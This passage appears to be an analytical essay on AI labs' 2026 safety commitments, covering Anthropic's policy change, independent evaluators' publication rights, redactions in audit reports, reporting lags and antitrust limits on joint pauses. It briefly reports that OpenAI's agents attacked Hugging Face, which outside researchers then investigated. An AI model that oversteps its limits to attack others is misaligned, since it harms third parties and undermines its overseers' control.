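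Anthropic relaxed its commitment before any rival had done the specific thing it feared, which fits the earlier point that doubts about rivals can weaken compliance as much as real failures do. The company said it would maintain or improve its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, so the change doesn't prove that it stopped taking any particular precaution.

The change may still have made later agreements harder. Thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep its old promises, but argues that people had relied on them and that breaking them damaged trust between companies. Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, which is a fair defence against the charge of deception but does less to reassure a rival deciding whether to rely on its next promise.

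### Why the lack of retaliation proves little

Of the five failures in 2026 described above, two were at OpenAI and one each at Anthropic, Meta and Google. Five cases without a relaxation would be only weak evidence that rivals rarely relax after a failure, even if the cases were independent and any relaxation would have become public. If the chance of a relaxation after each failure were 45 per cent, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in five cases. If companies admitted to only half of their relaxations, the chance of a relaxation after each failure could be 90 per cent with the same result.

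Companies have good reasons not to admit that they cut back safety testing in response to a rival's failure. A company that blamed a rival would reveal to customers and regulators that its safeguards had become weaker. It can also run fewer or shorter tests without changing any published policy. Outsiders would notice only if it had promised a specific number of tests by a specific date, and most developers had made no such promise to one another when these failures happened. The accord came at the end of September and had no deadlines until December.

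The failures also did not clearly violate a shared agreement. No accord existed when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so OpenAI's rivals had no joint obligations to stop meeting in return. Their behaviour shows how companies react to embarrassing accidents in a competitive industry. It is still unknown how they would react if one of them missed an agreed deadline that the others had made sacrifices to meet.

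### What evaluators may publish

Embedded evaluators could help rivals tell a missed test from a false alarm, but only if the evaluators can report what they find. Amodei said in September that they should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

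The companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not ask to approve full reports, but that it redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

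The concern about trade secrets is reasonable, because an evaluator who has seen how one company trains its models could take that knowledge to a competitor. But the same details may be needed to judge whether a model is dangerous, so a company can sometimes remove an embarrassing finding for a legitimate reason.

Suppose that 10 out of 100 audits find a serious failure. The companies redact trade secrets from 36 of the 90 clean reports, and their redactions also hide the failure in 5 of the other 10. A rival that reads only the published text sees 95 reports without a failure, 5 of which are misleading. If evaluators disclose which reports contain redactions, the rival knows that the 54 unredacted reports without a failure are reliable. The remaining 41 are more suspicious, but a rival that assumed they all hid failures would be wrong about 36 of them, or 88 per cent.

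Letting evaluators publish a short conclusion that the company can't edit would solve much of this problem. They could state whether they tested the released model, whether they found a serious failure and whether the redactions affected their conclusions, without describing how the model works.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how evaluators can depend on the company they examine. Two non-profit organisations, METR and Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI. According to Reuters, the researchers spent six days there over three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments.

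METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said that the edits had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also praised the access they eventually received. But they acknowledged that some of their choices reflected a worry that a harsher process might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. The model of self-reporting has the same trade-off, since a strong reaction to disclosed failures encourages concealment. Rivals reading such a report should bear in mind that the reviewers may have been tactful.

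The companies and evaluators also discussed having company staff observe embedded teams, and banning evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The ban would protect trade secrets and might reduce the risk of one person making the same mistake at several companies. But it would also prevent anyone from comparing two companies directly, which would make it harder to settle disputes over whose test was adequate.

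In September, more than 200 researchers signed a letter calling for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation. There appears to be no public record of how the negotiations ended. On 30 November, Amodei proposed that the law require embedded evaluators. This would reduce the companies' bargaining power if Congress agreed and also settled who controls the reports.

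Even accurate reports may come too late. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering the company's position up to 30 days before publication. It generally discloses departures from its described safeguards in the next report, so a departure just after one report's cut-off date might not become public for about seven months. A rival that wants to respond within a six-week audit period would need a faster source.

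Rivals may never learn of some failures. Anthropic lets staff report possible violations of its policy anonymously, investigates the reports and promptly informs its board if it confirms one that involves a material safety risk. It may also tell the public about such a case, but it has not promised to. An independent reviewer checks about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

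### The legal risk of responding together

Competitors that agree on how to punish a failure may break antitrust law. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and judge most others by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that a joint pause in AI development is a difficult case, because a court could see it as an agreement to limit output.

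On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow the improvement of their products. The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies almost entirely on press reports and executives' public statements.

Amodei wrote in his September essay that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. In their complaint, the consumers treat this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. These are allegations, and the complaint does not claim that the safety concerns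 are fake. But a company that publicly asks rivals to join a response to another developer's missed test would now have to expect a court to read the invitation.

Triple damages make even a weak lawsuit a serious financial risk. If a joint pause had cost customers $100 million, the damages could be $300 million, and a 10 per cent chance of losing would mean an expected cost of $30 million before legal fees. A company might accept that risk to prevent a catastrophe, but perhaps not to penalise a competitor for one late audit.

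The risk depends on how developers respond. The table gives a rough comparison, though Felstead stresses that the result in any real case would depend on the details of the agreement.

| Response to a missed test | Agreement among rivals | Likely antitrust concern |
|---|---|---|
| One company pauses or tests more on its own | No | Low |
| Companies share information about the fault | Usually | Moderate, and lower if they share only safety information |
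| All companies pause until the fault is repaired | Yes | High, because it limits output |
| Companies jointly exclude the one that failed | Yes | High, because it may look like a boycott |
| One company cuts its own testing in retaliation | No | Low |

The law therefore obstructs two of the more promising responses discussed earlier, excluding only the suspected company and voting on punishments, because both require competitors to decide together how to treat one of them. A company can retaliate by testing less without anyone's agreement, but this response is the most likely to leave the public with more untested models.

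Felstead suggests several ways to reduce the uncertainty. The law on joint research currently excludes agreements to restrict output, and Congress could amend it to cover temporary restrictions tied to a specific danger. Congress could also create an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, like the one for cybersecurity threats. Without new legislation, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could restore and update the guidance on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a plan before they carry it out.

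A narrow exemption for responding to failed tests might be easier to obtain than permission for a general slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and that the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging". The concern is real, since large companies could use shared safety rules to keep out smaller ones. An independent body that investigated failures and set penalties would reduce that danger, because a suspected company's competitors would no longer decide its punishment. The companies would still need legal advice on the agreement that gave the body its powers.
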